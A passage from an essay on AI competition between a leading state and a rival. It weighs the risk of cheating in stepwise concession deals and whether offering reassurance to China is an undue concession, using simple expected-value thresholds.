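A rival could accept chips, money and knowledge, promise restraint and continue its most dangerous work in secret. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a case in which adversaries restrained themselves because they shared a fear, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme.

Exchanging concessions in steps is the best response to the risk of cheating, because it limits how much a cheat can take. In the ten-step deal, the leader gains 5 if both sides complete it and loses 1 if the rival cheats at the start and the leader notices at once. It should try the deal unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above about 83%. If the leader would take five steps to notice, it could lose 5, and the deal is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is below 50%. If it noticed nothing until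 the end, that threshold would fall to 33%. The leader can therefore accept a higher chance of cheating if the verification tools can detect it sooner.

The objection also matters less for a plain assurance than for a deal that restricts the rival's AI work. A leader that promises not to subjugate its rival asks only that the rival doesn't attack, and it would notice most attacks, except for deniable sabotage.

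### Is reassurance an undue concession?

In June, Bessent said the biggest risk America faces in AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). From that point of view, it seems foolish to give China anything that helps it catch up, and rewarding a country for not attacking may teach it that threats work.

The objection is strongest when the rival would have stayed peaceful anyway. In the running example, the leader keeps the whole 10 if the rival doesn't attack and expects 4 if it does. Promising 0.4 a year leaves the leader with 6, so the offer is worth making only if the chance of an attack without it is above two-thirds. Most people would put the risk of a Chinese attack far lower. The threshold falls if war would be more destructive. If war would leave the leader with −20, for example, the threshold is about 13%.

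An offer that gives up less is much easier to justify. In the original example, an offer that took only 0.2 from the leader and removed the danger would be worth making if the chance of an attack was above about 3%. A sensible leader would therefore begin with small concessions, such as incident reports and a mutual promise not to attack AI projects, and keep the larger ones for when the danger is greater. It can also make each benefit depend on something the rival does in return, so that the rival earns it through restraint and gains nothing from threats.

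Bessent's fear is a reason to consider a mutual guarantee. If China might get ahead, the United States could one day need the assurance itself, and it would have a better chance of getting one while it still leads.
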